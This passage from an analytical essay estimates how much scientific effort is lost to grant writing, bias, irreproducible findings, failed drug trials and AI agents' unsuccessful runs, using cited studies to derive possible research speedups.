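Spending more time on a proposal did not appear to improve its chances. Each additional ten days of the lead researcher's time was associated with a 9% lower chance of success, but that difference could easily be random, and weak proposals may take longer to repair. Researchers also couldn't predict which of their own proposals would win. In 174 pairs of proposals from the same researcher, only one of the two won, and in 92 of those pairs the researcher had ranked the winner lower.

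Only nine of the 80 to 120 pages in each proposal held the key scientific information. In 2014 the Council shortened the form, cutting the number of data fields from 180 to 68 and the typical length from about 100 pages to 50. Barnett, Graves and colleagues (2015), in *The impact of a streamlined funding application process on application time*, repeated the survey and found that the average application took 38 days, up from 34. That adds 67 working years for the same number of applications.

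Three-quarters of the respondents still preferred the new system, and the time people spent logged in to the online form fell by half. Some said they spent the saved time on the scientific plan. The two surveys reached different volunteers, and the Council had also changed its formatting rules, so people had to rewrite old material. The evidence that the new system added four days is therefore weaker than the evidence that it did not save much time.

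### A model of the competition

Barnett and colleagues suspected that applicants decide how much time to spend based on the prize and the competition, regardless of the form's length. Gross and Bergstrom (2019) work out the consequences of that behaviour mathematically in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*.

Suppose a funder can support a share p of applicants. Each applicant has a project worth v to science and chooses how strong a proposal to write. A stronger proposal takes more time, which the applicant could have spent doing science. Good ideas are easier to write up well, so in Gross and Bergstrom's example the amount of science given up to reach a given standard is proportional to 1/v.

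Suppose also that reviewers rank the proposals perfectly. Applicants with better ideas then raise their standard until those below the line give up. The applicant exactly on the line, whose project is worth v\*, gives up when matching the others would cost as much science as the grant would make possible. Everyone who wins has to write to that standard. A winner with a project worth v therefore loses

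waste = v\* · (v\*/v)

The weakest winning project, with v = v\*, wastes as much as it is worth. Better projects are worth more than they waste only because they are easier to write up.

In Gross and Bergstrom's example, project values run from 0.25 to 1, with poor ideas common and excellent ones rare, so v\* = 1 − ¾√p. At Australia's success rate of 21%, v\* is 0.66. The average winning project is worth 0.77, and its proposal takes effort worth 0.56. If a grant also brings the winner a promotion or prestige worth v₀, applicants put more effort into their proposals and the waste rises to (v\* + v₀) · (v\*/v), with no gain to science. In the last column, v₀ is 0.25.

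| Share of applicants who win | Average value of a winning project | Average waste | Net gain | Net gain with prestige |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 21% | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | −0.19 |

When only 1% of applicants can win, the winners' ideas are all worth between 0.925 and 1. None of them has much advantage over the applicant at the cutoff, so they put almost as much into their applications as they stand to gain. If winning also brings prestige, the competition does more harm than good at a success rate of 21%.

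Gross and Bergstrom did not take these values from data, and real reviewers are far from perfect. Surprisingly, imperfect review removes some of the waste, because top applicants have less reason to polish a proposal when the panel can't tell excellent from very good. In the perfect-review version, no applicants fail because everyone below the line stays out, whereas 79% of the Australian proposals failed.

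The example also seems to exaggerate the waste greatly. It implies that when 21% of applications succeed, applicants use up 73% of the value of the funded science, whereas Herbert and colleagues estimate the salary cost at 14% of the budget. The two figures would agree only if a day of an applicant's time were worth about five times the day's salary to science, or if the survey missed most of the cost.

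The model's explanation of why shorter forms save so little is more convincing. Its formula for waste doesn't include the difficulty of writing. If proposals become easier to write, everyone writes better ones until they spend as much effort as before. Similarly, Gross and Bergstrom mention that two divisions of the US National Science Foundation switched to a two-stage process in 2012 without reducing applicants' total workload by much. The formula also leaves out the value of planning. If writing a proposal sharpens the researcher's ideas enough to make up for a third of the effort, as Gross and Bergstrom assume, applicants put in more effort until the part they don't recover is as large as it would be without that benefit.

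By the same reasoning, a program that drafted proposals in minutes would raise the standard for everyone and free little time. Hanson's objection applies here too, because many AIs that had to compete for laboratory time by writing proposals would face the same contest, while a single AI that allocated its own resources would avoid it.

Gross and Bergstrom propose a partial lottery as a remedy. If 45% of applicants qualify and the funder picks the winners from among them at random, the net gain per grant is the same as in a competition with a 45% success rate, however few win. In the table's 1% case, a lottery would raise the gain from 0.05 to 0.28, but the average funded project would be worth 0.66 instead of 0.95.

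### Reviewing and reformatting

Researchers spent more than 100 million hours reviewing papers for journals in 2020, according to *A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, 2021). The paper converts this into more than 15,000 years, which must be years of 24-hour days. At 1,725 working hours a year, 100 million hours is about 58,000 working years. The time of reviewers in the United States alone was worth over $1.5 billion.

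Peer review takes a modest share of an individual researcher's time. A survey in *The political economy of academic publishing* found that Austrian social scientists wrote an average of 7.55 reviews in 2019 and spent 7.35 hours on each. That comes to 55 hours, or about 3% of a working year. Reformatting manuscripts to suit each journal takes about as long. *Scientific sinkhole* cites an earlier survey by the same team, which found a median of 14 hours per manuscript and 52 hours per person each year.

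Peer reviewers catch some errors and help readers decide what to trust. Reformatting a paper for another journal is the routine work most likely to be pure waste, because the style of a reference list makes no difference to the science.

### What happens when someone removes the friction?

In the 1990s, after agencies had relaxed some of their rules, the FDP asked more than 2,500 academics what they had done with the time they saved. Schneider and colleagues report that 90% of that time went to scholarly activity, and that 73% of this share, or about two-thirds of all the time saved, went directly to research. Some respondents expected other paperwork to take up much of the saved time.

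Fast Grants, an emergency programme for COVID-19 research that began in April 2020, went much further, with a short application form and decisions within days. Patrick Collison, Tyler Cowen and Patrick Hsu, who helped run it, described a survey of the recipients in *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (2021). Of those who replied, 57% said they spent more than a quarter of their time on grant applications, and 78% said they would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding however they liked.

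If the respondents are right, the funding system takes up scientists' time and also pushes able people towards questions they consider second best. But the respondents had all just received money from the people asking, and answers to a hypothetical question can't show whether scientists who changed direction a lot would do better work.

*Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, compared two groups of biologists. The first was funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity that supports selected biologists for several years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. The second had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied on standard grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which were shorter and tied to a particular project. After weighting the groups to make their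 earlier records similar, the economists estimated that Hughes funding raised the number of papers by 39%, and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. The Hughes scientists also produced more flops, as one would expect of people taking larger risks.

Some of the near-doubling of top papers may be due to selection. The Institute chooses scientists it expects to do well, and weighting can correct only for differences that appear in their records. Its investigators also gain money and prestige as well as freedom. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gain came from fewer applications, or whether an average scientist would benefit as much.

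A randomised trial could separate these causes. Myers (2023) reports in *Experimentation at NIH* that experimental evidence had never motivated any NIH policy, and that it was still unknown whether the agency could drop parts of its application form without harm. The physicist Leo Szilard satirised grant review as early as 1948, imagining a foundation for the "retardation of scientific progress". Yet *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* points out that funders still lack tools for measuring how efficient their reviewing is.

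### From hours to a speedup

Much of the administration in the FDP's table serves a purpose. Somebody has to order reagents and manage staff, whoever pays for the research. Accounts and reports let taxpayers see where their money went. Almost 80% of investigators who work with animals, and about 70% of those who work with human subjects, said that the rules for such work took substantial time away from research. But these rules protect the animals and volunteers, and they would apply equally to experiments that a machine designed.

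The National Academies accept the need for oversight but object to rules that treat low-risk work as dangerous or that differ between agencies for no good reason. Sixty-two percent of the federal research rules that agencies had introduced or substantially changed since 1991 dated from 2014 to 2024. The investigators thought, on average, that skilled assistants could take on about 27% of their administrative work. This would free the scientists' time, but the assistants would still have to do the work.

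The formula 1/(1 − w) turns these shares into effort speedups. With w at 44.3%, the highest of the FDP's figures, and every freed hour as productive as the rest, the results are:

| Change | Effort speedup |
|---|---|
| Assistants take over 27% of the administration (counting only the investigator's time) | 1.2 |
| Half of the administration disappears | 1.4 |
| All of it disappears | 1.8 |
| All of it disappears, with journal reviewing and reformatting too | 2.1 |

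The last row is only a rough ceiling because it combines surveys of quite different people and assumes that the FDP's categories leave out reviewing time and count reformatting as active research. If two-thirds of the freed hours went into research, as in the 1990s, the factor would fall from 1.8 to 1.5. In the invented laboratory above, where junior researchers do most of the work, removing all administration would give a factor of only 1.2.

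A machine would also have no students to teach or patients to see. If the 2012 investigators had the same overheads on all their research, active research took up about 29% of their working time, and someone who did nothing else would get 3.5 times as much done. Most of the difference between 1.8 and 3.5 comes from work that universities and hospitals want done for its own sake. That work isn't wasted research effort, but it belongs on Yudkowsky's list of things scientists do besides working on their scientific problem. Even with the 3.5-fold gain, a tenfold speedup would require getting about three times as much done in the hours that scientists already count as active research.

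## How much work is lost to error and bias?

Some of the hours scientists count as active research go into studies nobody can use. The best-known estimate of this loss is that 85% of biomedical research is avoidable waste. It comes from Chalmers and Glasziou (2009), *Avoidable waste in the production and reporting of research evidence*, a short article in the medical journal *The Lancet*.

### Where the 85% comes from

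A study can lose its value when researchers choose the question, design the study, decide whether to publish, or write the report. Chalmers and Glasziou put the loss at roughly half at each of the last three stages. In a later article, Glasziou and Chalmers, in *Is 85% of health research really “wasted”?*, follow 100 projects through them. About 50 reach publication, 25 of those have a report complete enough for others to use, and 12.5 of those have no serious, avoidable flaw in their design. The share lost is

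1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 87.5%

which they had rounded down to 85%. They admit that their own first reaction was disbelief.

The strongest evidence is on how much research goes unpublished. A review of 79 follow-up studies found that only 53% of projects described in conference abstracts had been published in full after nine years, and the figure for registered clinical trials is about half. This work is not entirely lost, because an abstract reports part of the result and the people who ran an unpublished trial still know what it found.

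The half lost to poor reporting combines several faults. About 40% of trial reports describe the treatment too vaguely for a doctor to copy it, which is a particular problem for treatments such as setting up a stroke unit. Reports also omit more than half of the outcomes that researchers planned to measure. Some of this is easy to repair. Reviewers could raise the share of trials with a usable description from 60% to 90% by checking references and writing to the authors.

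The estimate of half for flawed design is the weakest. Chalmers and Glasziou cite a study that checked whether 234 trials from leading journals properly kept the doctors who enrol patients from knowing which treatment the next one would get. This concealment was inadequate in 18% of the trials and unclear in another 26%. But some of the "unclear" trials may have concealed the treatment properly and not said so, which is a fault of reporting. Chalmers and Glasziou also count studies whose designers ignored earlier work. Of 24 researchers whose trials had been added to existing reviews, only 11 had known of those reviews when they planned the trial. A trial planned without that knowledge may be redundant, but its result can still be correct. Another article by Glasziou and Chalmers, *Ill informed replications will increase our avoidable waste of research*, cites a later assessment that found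 major avoidable flaws in more than 40% of trials, close to the original estimate of half.

The estimate leaves out badly chosen questions and slow regulation, so the true loss could be larger. For example, only 9% of patients with knee arthritis wanted more research on drugs, but over 80% of the randomised trials in these patients tested drugs.

Applying the figure to all biomedical research requires a much bigger assumption. In the UK, less than 10% of government and charitable spending on biomedical research went to evaluating treatments, and more than two-thirds went to basic research. Chalmers and Glasziou thought it reasonable to assume that other kinds of research have the same problems. That may be true, but a laboratory that leaves a failed experiment in a notebook and tries a better one the next week loses far less than a hospital that never publishes a five-year trial.

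### An eightfold gain?

If only 12.5% of the work is useful, the formula 1/(1 − w) gives an effort speedup of 8. Few people would conclude that medicine could advance eight times as fast if researchers designed and reported their trials properly, and Glasziou and Chalmers don't claim this.

The losses may not be independent. Glasziou and Chalmers took the reporting figures from published studies only, so combining the publication and reporting losses is sound, but they assume that badly designed studies are as likely to be published as good ones. Even if that assumption is wrong, at most 25 of the 100 projects can survive, because half are published and half of those have usable reports. If all 25 were well designed, the gain would be a factor of 4.

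A more serious problem is that the calculation gives a flawed study no value at all. In *90% of scientific research is crap*, the statistician Adrian Barnett (2025) distinguishes fraud from avoidable errors, and both from studies that did not go to plan but taught the researchers how to do the next one better. If bad design and bad reporting each halve a study's value, the useful share is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 28%, and the gain is 3.6.

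Much of that gain would come from publishing finished trials, which takes persistence rather than better reasoning. If only the designs improved, the gain would be 1.3.

| Assumptions | Useful share today | Useful share afterwards | Effort speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent halves, flawed studies worthless | 12.5% | 100% | 8 |
| Greatest possible overlap between the flaws | 25% | 100% | 4 |
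| Independent halves, bad design or reporting costs half the value | 28% | 100% | 3.6 |
| The same, but only the designs improve | 28% | 37.5% | 1.3 |

A single AI that kept complete records of its own experiments would avoid the losses from unpublished and badly reported studies, though it would still inherit the gaps in the human literature. People could fill some of those gaps now. Glasziou and Chalmers suggest that rescuing unpublished and badly reported studies might recover up to 75% of the waste, but that figure seems to include studies with bad designs. By their figures, a complete rescue would quadruple the number of sound, usable projects from 12.5 to 50 in every 100, which recovers 43% of the waste. They expect it to cost a few percent of the research budget.

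### Why sound methods produce false findings

A well-designed and fully reported study can still reach a false conclusion. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if data at least as extreme would turn up less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. It is easy to misread this as a 95% chance that the finding is true. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, set out what the chance depends on:

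chance that a positive finding is true = (1 − β)R / ((1 − β)R + α)

Here R is the number of true hypotheses a field tests for each false one. The power, 1 − β, is the chance that a study detects a real effect, and α is the chance of a false alarm, normally 0.05. Ioannidis then adds a term for bias, u, which is the share of otherwise negative results that researchers report as positive. They might try several analyses and keep the best, or change which outcome counts.

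If 100 of 1,100 possible causes of a disease are real, R is 1/10. With a power of 80%, researchers detect 80 of the real causes, and 5% of the 1,000 false ones also test positive. In the second row of the table, u is 0.30, Ioannidis's value for exploratory studies of this kind.

| | Real causes reported | False causes reported | Chance that a positive finding is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 80 | 50 | 62% |
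| Bias of 0.30 | 86 | 335 | 20% |

Chance alone would make more than a third of the findings false, and no reasoner could prevent that without running larger studies or demanding stronger evidence. But bias causes most of the false findings. By the same method, Ioannidis estimates that a positive result from a large, well-run randomised trial is true about 85% of the time, if the treatment had an even chance of working beforehand. He estimates that about one in four positive results from small, early trials are true.

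In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, a response that reuses Ioannidis's title, Steven Goodman and Sander Greenland (2007) agree that many findings are false but reject his claim to have proved that most are. They object that he counts only whether a result is significant at the 5% level, so very strong evidence gets no more credit than evidence that barely qualifies. They also object that his bias term, u, prevents a positive result from multiplying the odds on a hypothesis by more than 1/u, however large the study is. With u at 0.10, which Ioannidis treats as minimal, a positive result can raise odds of 1 to 10 to even odds at most. In his examples, a finding is more than 50% likely to be true only if the hypothesis started at 50% or more, which makes the argument partly circular.

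Goodman and Greenland also dispute his claim that findings are less reliable in fields where many teams compete. They argue that more studies increase the number of false positives but not their proportion.

In a reply also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Ioannidis (2007) answered that his formulas work with any significance threshold, and that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies have p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 anyway. He wrote that even without bias, the chance that a positive finding is true probably stays below 50% outside randomised and very large studies. In the example above, the chance is 29% if the power is 20%, but at least 50% if the power is 80%.

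The two sides agree on the arithmetic but disagree about the values of R and u. Nobody has measured these for science as a whole, so the word "most" in the title is a judgment. The model also treats every hypothesis as either true or false. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* considers the alternative, in which effects vary smoothly in size and many "false" findings are real effects too small to matter.

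Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) point out in *Most Published Research Findings Are False* that repeating a study helps a great deal. If a second unbiased team tests the 130 positive findings in the first row of the table, 64 real causes and two or three false ones will pass. A finding that passes has a 96% chance of being true, up from 62% before the second test. A false positive therefore wastes little effort if researchers check it before building on it, but much more if they don't.

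### What happens when people repeat the studies

The largest recent test is part of SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 positive findings from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Other researchers reviewed each plan in advance, and the teams used the original materials where they could. The new data showed a statistically significant effect in the same direction for 49% of the papers, no clear effect for 40%, and a significant effect in the opposite direction for 10%. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

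Replication rates depend on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen definitions and got rates from 29% to 75%. The highest rate came from pooling the original and new data, which counts the original result as evidence that it replicated.

Laboratory biology has done no better. In the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, which reported in 2025, more than fifty laboratories repeated experiments from the country's biomedical papers, and between 15% and 45% of the results were replicated, depending on the criterion. In 2021 the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology reported on 50 experiments from 23 influential papers, and the effects were typically 85% smaller than in the originals. Its staff had hoped to repeat 193 experiments but could not write a full protocol for any of them from the published paper alone, which is good evidence that unusable reporting extends well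 beyond clinical trials. The Open Science Collaboration's 2015 study, which drew wide attention to replication, repeated 100 psychology experiments and got significant results in 36%, compared with 97% of the originals.

These results don't show that half of the findings are false. Tyner and colleagues chose only positive results, and some of those overestimated the effect by chance, so a repetition would find a smaller one. Their replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect an effect as large as the original. But if the true correlation was 0.10, a replication with their median sample of 545 would detect it only about 65% of the time, and an original study with the median sample of 206 would have detected it about 30% of the time.

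A replication may also get a different result because the setting has changed. Someone repeating a 2009 study that showed Americans a picture of President Obama has to decide whether to use Obama again or the current president, and either choice could alter the result. Even a successful replication proves less than it seems, because both studies can contain the same mistake.

In a medical example from Glasziou and Chalmers, the first trial of steroids for women in premature labour found that the drugs clearly reduced deaths among newborn babies. Only two of the next seven trials found a statistically significant reduction, so someone simply counting results would record five failures. But most of the trials were too small to detect the benefit reliably, and all eight together gave stronger evidence for it than the first trial alone.

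Other SCORE teams looked for errors without collecting new data. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. Researchers reran the original analysis in 143 papers and got at least approximately the same result in 74%. When at least five analysts each chose their own method for the same data, 74% of their analyses led to the original conclusion and 24% showed no clear effect.

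People could also predict which findings would replicate. On the best measure for each, groups who discussed the claims were right 76% of the time, and traders who bet on them were right 78% of the time. Three automated systems built for the programme were not consistently effective. If forecasters were right 77% of the time about good and bad findings alike, a researcher who built only on findings the forecasters trusted would see the share that replicate rise from 49% to 76%, but would also discard about 11 good findings in every 100 papers. Because the forecasters were judging finished studies, they could have warned people against relying on a weak result but could not have saved the money spent producing it.

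### The search for depression genes

Candidate-gene research on depression was a false lead that occupied a field for years. Researchers picked a gene that seemed biologically relevant, such as the one for the protein that carries serotonin back into nerve cells (the target of many antidepressants), and checked whether some variants were more common in people with depression. *The Genetics of Major Depression*, a review written in 2013, reports that a search for articles on depression and genetic association returned more than 1,500 results. Researchers had tested almost 200 genes, and few groups agreed with one another.

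The studies were far too small. One analysis of the serotonin gene pooled 39 studies with 6,836 patients, an average of 175 per study, and found that a variant raised the odds of depression by 9%. According to the review, a reliable test of such an effect needs a sample of 9,575.

In *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (2019), Border and colleagues tested the 18 genes most often studied for links to depression, all of which had been studied at least ten times. In preregistered analyses of samples ranging from 62,138 to 443,264 people, they looked for effects of variants in these genes, alone and in combination with experiences such as childhood trauma. They found no support for the earlier claims, and the 18 genes were no more closely associated with depression than other genes. They concluded that most of the published associations were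 probably false positives, and that errors in measuring depression were unlikely to explain their result.

The 1,500 articles are only a rough measure of the wasted effort. Some of them reported negative results or scans of the whole genome, and the count stops in 2013. The early studies also look like an unavoidable dead end. Researchers could at first afford to examine only a few variants, and nobody knew that thousands of genes each contribute a little to the risk of depression, so it was reasonable to study a gene with a plausible role.

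Later researchers had much less excuse. In 2007, Moonesinghe and colleagues reported that, of 166 associations between genes and common diseases studied at least three times, only six had replicated consistently. Ioannidis had already worked through a hypothetical search for schizophrenia genes, in which ten of 100,000 variants matter and a study has 60% power. A finding that barely passed the 5% threshold would have about a 12 in 10,000 chance of being true. An ideal reasoner would have stopped running small studies around then, and waited for the large samples or helped to collect them.

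Some researchers still look for effects of single genetic variants. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a 2026 review, covers studies of whether such variants change how exercise affects people. It describes large, consistent effects of this kind as statistically unlikely, and notes that earlier studies often had modest samples and many possible ways to analyse them. Having so many options lets researchers find support for an idea they already believe.

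### How scientists judge their own ideas

Mercier and Heintz (2013), in *Scientists' Argumentative Reasoning*, argue that reasoning evolved to help people persuade others and judge others' arguments. If so, people should be good at defending their own views, poor at finding faults in them, and much better at finding faults in other people's. Mercier and Heintz conclude that this is as true of scientists as of anyone else.

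In one experiment, physical scientists, psychologists and ministers of religion had to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6 by proposing other triples and being told whether they fit the rule. The scientists rarely tried triples that might disprove their guesses, and fewer than 40% of them found the rule. The ministers seemed better at questioning their guesses. The task was unrelated to the scientists' work, but in another experiment psychologists reviewed a fake article in their own field. They were much more critical when its results contradicted the theory they favoured, and even rated the presentation of the data lower.

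This bias is hard to distinguish from good sense. A scientist with strong evidence for a theory should doubt a single result that contradicts it, since the result is more likely to be wrong than the theory. Observers of working laboratories found that scientists blamed unexpected results on technical problems almost 90% of the time. Mercier and Heintz think the tests could hardly have been wrong that often, and colleagues who heard about the same results were more willing to take them seriously.

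Bias can also lead someone to the right answer. When the physicist Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron, his 1913 paper used 58 of his 140 observations of oil drops. He decided which observations to trust partly from his belief that there was a smallest charge. His rival Felix Ehrenhaft began with the same belief but accepted the messy data and concluded that smaller charges existed. Millikan was right, and an ideal reasoner would also have given weight to the theory, but it would have worked out how much weight the evidence justified.

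### What criticism already corrects

Other people catch many of the mistakes that scientists miss in their own work. In the laboratories that the psychologist Kevin Dunbar studied, junior scientists made hasty excuses for awkward results, and their colleagues rejected these excuses at the next meeting. Senior scientists had learned to expect such objections and went straight to other explanations. Mercier and Heintz contrast the tight proofs Isaac Newton prepared for his critics with the vague allegories in his alchemical notes, which he never meant to publish.

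Criticism works best when the other side can answer. Someone who reviews a paper alone gets no immediate reply to their objections, so the review can be as biased as the reviewer's own research. Discussion also resolves disagreements faster when people share standards of proof. For example, most leading mathematicians accepted Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem within a few years, although it ruined a central research programme.

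Scientists change their minds faster than Planck's remark that new theories win because their opponents die suggests. Geologists developed the theory of plate tectonics in the mid-1960s, it was in textbooks by the early 1970s, and nearly 90% of a sample of American geologists considered it established by the end of the 1970s. Studies of how theories spread have found that older scientists are barely more resistant to new theories than younger ones. This weakens one of Yudkowsky's less charitable explanations for why adding scientists does so little.

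But a scientist who accepts good arguments may still discourage other people from making them. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the specialties of 452 eminent life scientists who died early with similar specialties whose eminent scientists were still alive. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the specialty, while papers by people who had never worked with the scientist rose by a little over 8%. Those papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

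So outsiders with useful ideas had apparently been staying away. They may have expected to lose a competition with the stars, so their absence doesn't prove that the stars were biased or blocked anyone. An AI that dominated a field could deter other researchers, human or artificial, in the same way. The increase is also modest, and some of the newcomers would otherwise have done good work elsewhere.

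The example of 1,100 possible causes of disease gives a rough idea of how much effort an unbiased reasoner could save. With bias, researchers have 421 positive findings to follow up, of which 86 are real. Without it, they have 130, of which 80 are real. Suppose that one follow-up study settles each case. If that study takes as much effort as the original test, removing the bias yields only about 1.15 times as many confirmed causes for the same effort, because most of the effort goes into the original 1,100 tests. If it takes ten times as much, as it might when the next step is a clinical trial, the factor is 2.1. The factor can't exceed about 3, however much effort the follow-up takes.

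Even those figures hold only if nobody catches a false finding before the follow-up begins. If criticism from colleagues already removed half of the false findings in both cases, the 2.1 would fall to about 1.6.

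## How much effort ends in dead ends, and could it be avoided?

Researchers can design a study well, judge it fairly and report it in full, and still reach a dead end. Journals publish few of these, so anyone counting them has to look to laboratory meetings, drug companies' accounts and the logs of AI agents.

### Surprises in the laboratory

Kevin Dunbar taped the weekly meetings of three leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university. *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein, Dunbar and colleagues, 2004) analysed 12 of these meetings. The scientists discussed 165 experiments with 417 results, and 223 of the results (53%) contradicted their predictions. A profile of Dunbar, quoted in Foresight Institute's *Learning from science*, puts the share above 75% in some laboratories. These shares could be somewhat high, because people may spend more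 of a meeting on puzzles than on results they expected.

The scientists first blamed their methods, such as a wrong incubation temperature, for 196 of the 223 surprising results. They followed up 154, and 84 of those happened again. They then offered a theoretical explanation for 51 of the 84 and still blamed the method for the other 33.

Mercier and Heintz doubted that methods could fail as often as scientists claim. Of the 154 surprises that somebody checked, 70 did not recur and 33 recurred but still looked like faults of method. Method therefore seemed to be at fault in 103 cases, or 67%, compared with the 88% that the scientists first blamed on it. The scientists were too quick to blame the method, but they were right about two-thirds of the time, assuming their final verdicts were correct.

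Of these surprises, 51 led scientists to rethink a theory, so a surprise is not necessarily a dead end. According to Times Higher Education, Dunbar told a conference that he never saw anyone propose a theory because of one unexpected finding; they waited for a pattern. The more likely losses are the experiments that went wrong for technical reasons and the 69 surprises that nobody followed up. If a third of those 69 were real, the same share as among the surprises that were checked, the laboratories missed about 23 leads. The true number is probably lower, because scientists presumably checked the most promising surprises first.

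### What failed drugs cost

About one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. *Need for NAMs*, a review of 25 publications, collected 60 estimates of the failure rate for drugs that entered trials from 1963 onwards, and the lowest was above 60%. *Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals* gives the number of trials behind each approved product, from which one can work out where drugs fail:

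| Phase | Main question | Trials for each approved product | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the drug safe, and how does the body handle it? | 8.53 | 60% |
| 2 | Does it help patients? | 5.08 | 35% |
| 3 | Does the benefit hold up in larger trials? | 1.79 | 56% |

Drug candidates fail more than seven times as often as they succeed, but failures take up only about two-thirds of the spending because most never reach the last and largest trials. Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, estimated that a new drug costs $172.7 million on average counting only the money spent on that drug, and $515.8 million including the failures. A company that could pick the winners in advance would therefore get about three times as many drugs for its money.

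Other sources give different shares for the same loss. *Repurposing biosimilars, rethinking costs* cites Sertkaya and colleagues for 39.1%. This figure divides the same $343 million by a total cost of $879.3 million, which also includes the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* puts the share at about 75%. At that share, perfect foresight would give a fourfold gain.

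Drug companies have begun using AI to choose molecules, but so far this seems to have prevented mainly the cheapest failures, those in phase 1. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* reports that molecules from AI-based companies passed phase 1 about 80% to 90% of the time, well above the historical average, but passed phase 2 only about 40% of the time, close to the historical average. A safe molecule can still fail because it targets the wrong part of the disease. The sample was small, and *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites critics who point out that most of these programmes chose well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely. If 85% of drugs passed phase 1 and nothing else changed, a company would need 6 phase 1 trials for each approval instead of 8.5, but just as many phase 2 and phase 3 trials as before.

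### Counting the failures of AI agents

The most exact count of failed work comes from AI agents, because developers can log every step they take. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 24,008 runs by 21 models on 228 tasks, using records from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The 31.6% of runs that missed their task's reference score used 59.2% of the tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and 90.2% of the money.

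| Type of task | Runs that missed the reference score |
|---|---|
| Open-ended machine-learning research (RE-Bench) | 73.4% |
| Moderately difficult tasks (HCAST) | 47.0% |
| Simple, well-defined tasks (SWAA) | 0.7% |

Failed drugs tend to cost less than successful ones, but these failed runs cost far more than the successful runs. That is partly because the failures were mostly on hard tasks, which take longer whether or not the agent succeeds. With waste at 90.2%, the formula 1/(1 − w) would give an effort speedup of about 10, but spending the saved money on more runs like the successful ones would mostly produce more answers to easy questions.

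The token figures are also not quite consistent. Liu and colleagues report an average of 2.58 million tokens for a run that fell short and 300,000 for one that succeeded. If 31.6% of runs fell short, those runs should have used about 80% of the tokens, rather than the reported 59.2%. Some of the averages may cover only part of the data.

Liu and colleagues also report that 44.8% of all tokens went into "dead-end exploration", meaning runs with no measurable improvement. Another 14.4% went into runs that rediscovered other agents' solutions but still missed the reference score. Since both kinds of run missed their aim, 59.2% of all tokens went into dead ends.

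They argue that none of this effort was wasted, because a failed run rules out an approach and narrows the search for the next agent. A failed run is wasted only if the next agent can't see the record and repeats the failure. By that standard, though, much of the effort probably was wasted, because the data contain an average of 105 runs per task and few of the failures can have been the first of their kind. METR needed separate attempts at the same task to measure the models, so the data are weak evidence of how often agents would repeat each other's failures in a real research project. The data also include models as old as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and current agents would do better on the same tasks.

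Agents that choose their own research ideas fail much more often. *DeepScientist* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that spent a month trying to improve on the best published methods for three problems in AI: detecting machine-written text, making language models run faster, and finding which agent in a team caused a mistake. It generated about 5,000 ideas, tested about 1,100 of them and made 21 advances, or about one for every 240 ideas and every 52 tests. Some gains were small. Its best method for speeding up language models was 1.9% faster than the one it replaced.

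Even an apparent success may turn out to be unsound or already known. Jansen (2025) reports that another system, CodeScientist, produced 19 potential discoveries, and human experts judged only six sound and new.

### Failures that nobody hears about

Scientists keep much poorer records of failure than agents do. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a study of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, which found that researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of their null results. It also cites a finding that 96% of ordinary psychology papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of registered reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the result. So more than half of the hypotheses in the registered reports failed, much like the predictions in Dunbar's laboratories. Researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they already doubt,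 which would lower the share of positive results.

The estimate that 85% of biomedical research is waste already includes this unpublished work, but not the time other people lose by trying the same thing. Lee argues that researchers often discover, months or years into a project, that somebody else tried the approach and quietly gave up. He gives no figure for how often this happens, and one would be very hard to get. Merton could count multiple discoveries because the discoverers published, but two laboratories that fail in the same way may never learn of each other.

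Not all of these failures would be worth publishing. Lee separates sound experiments with negative results from experiments that failed because of a poor method. Other researchers can learn something about nature from the first kind, but the second is useful only if they are likely to make the same mistake. With a third kind, nobody can tell whether the idea or the execution was at fault.

Liu and colleagues tested whether keeping records of abandoned approaches helps. They asked AI agents questions about what had gone wrong in research projects. The agents scored 81.4% with records that included the abandoned approaches and 15.7% with papers written in the usual style. On five open-ended research tasks, records of earlier failures sped up progress, but they could also keep a capable agent from trying approaches very different from earlier ones.

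### Could a better planner have known?

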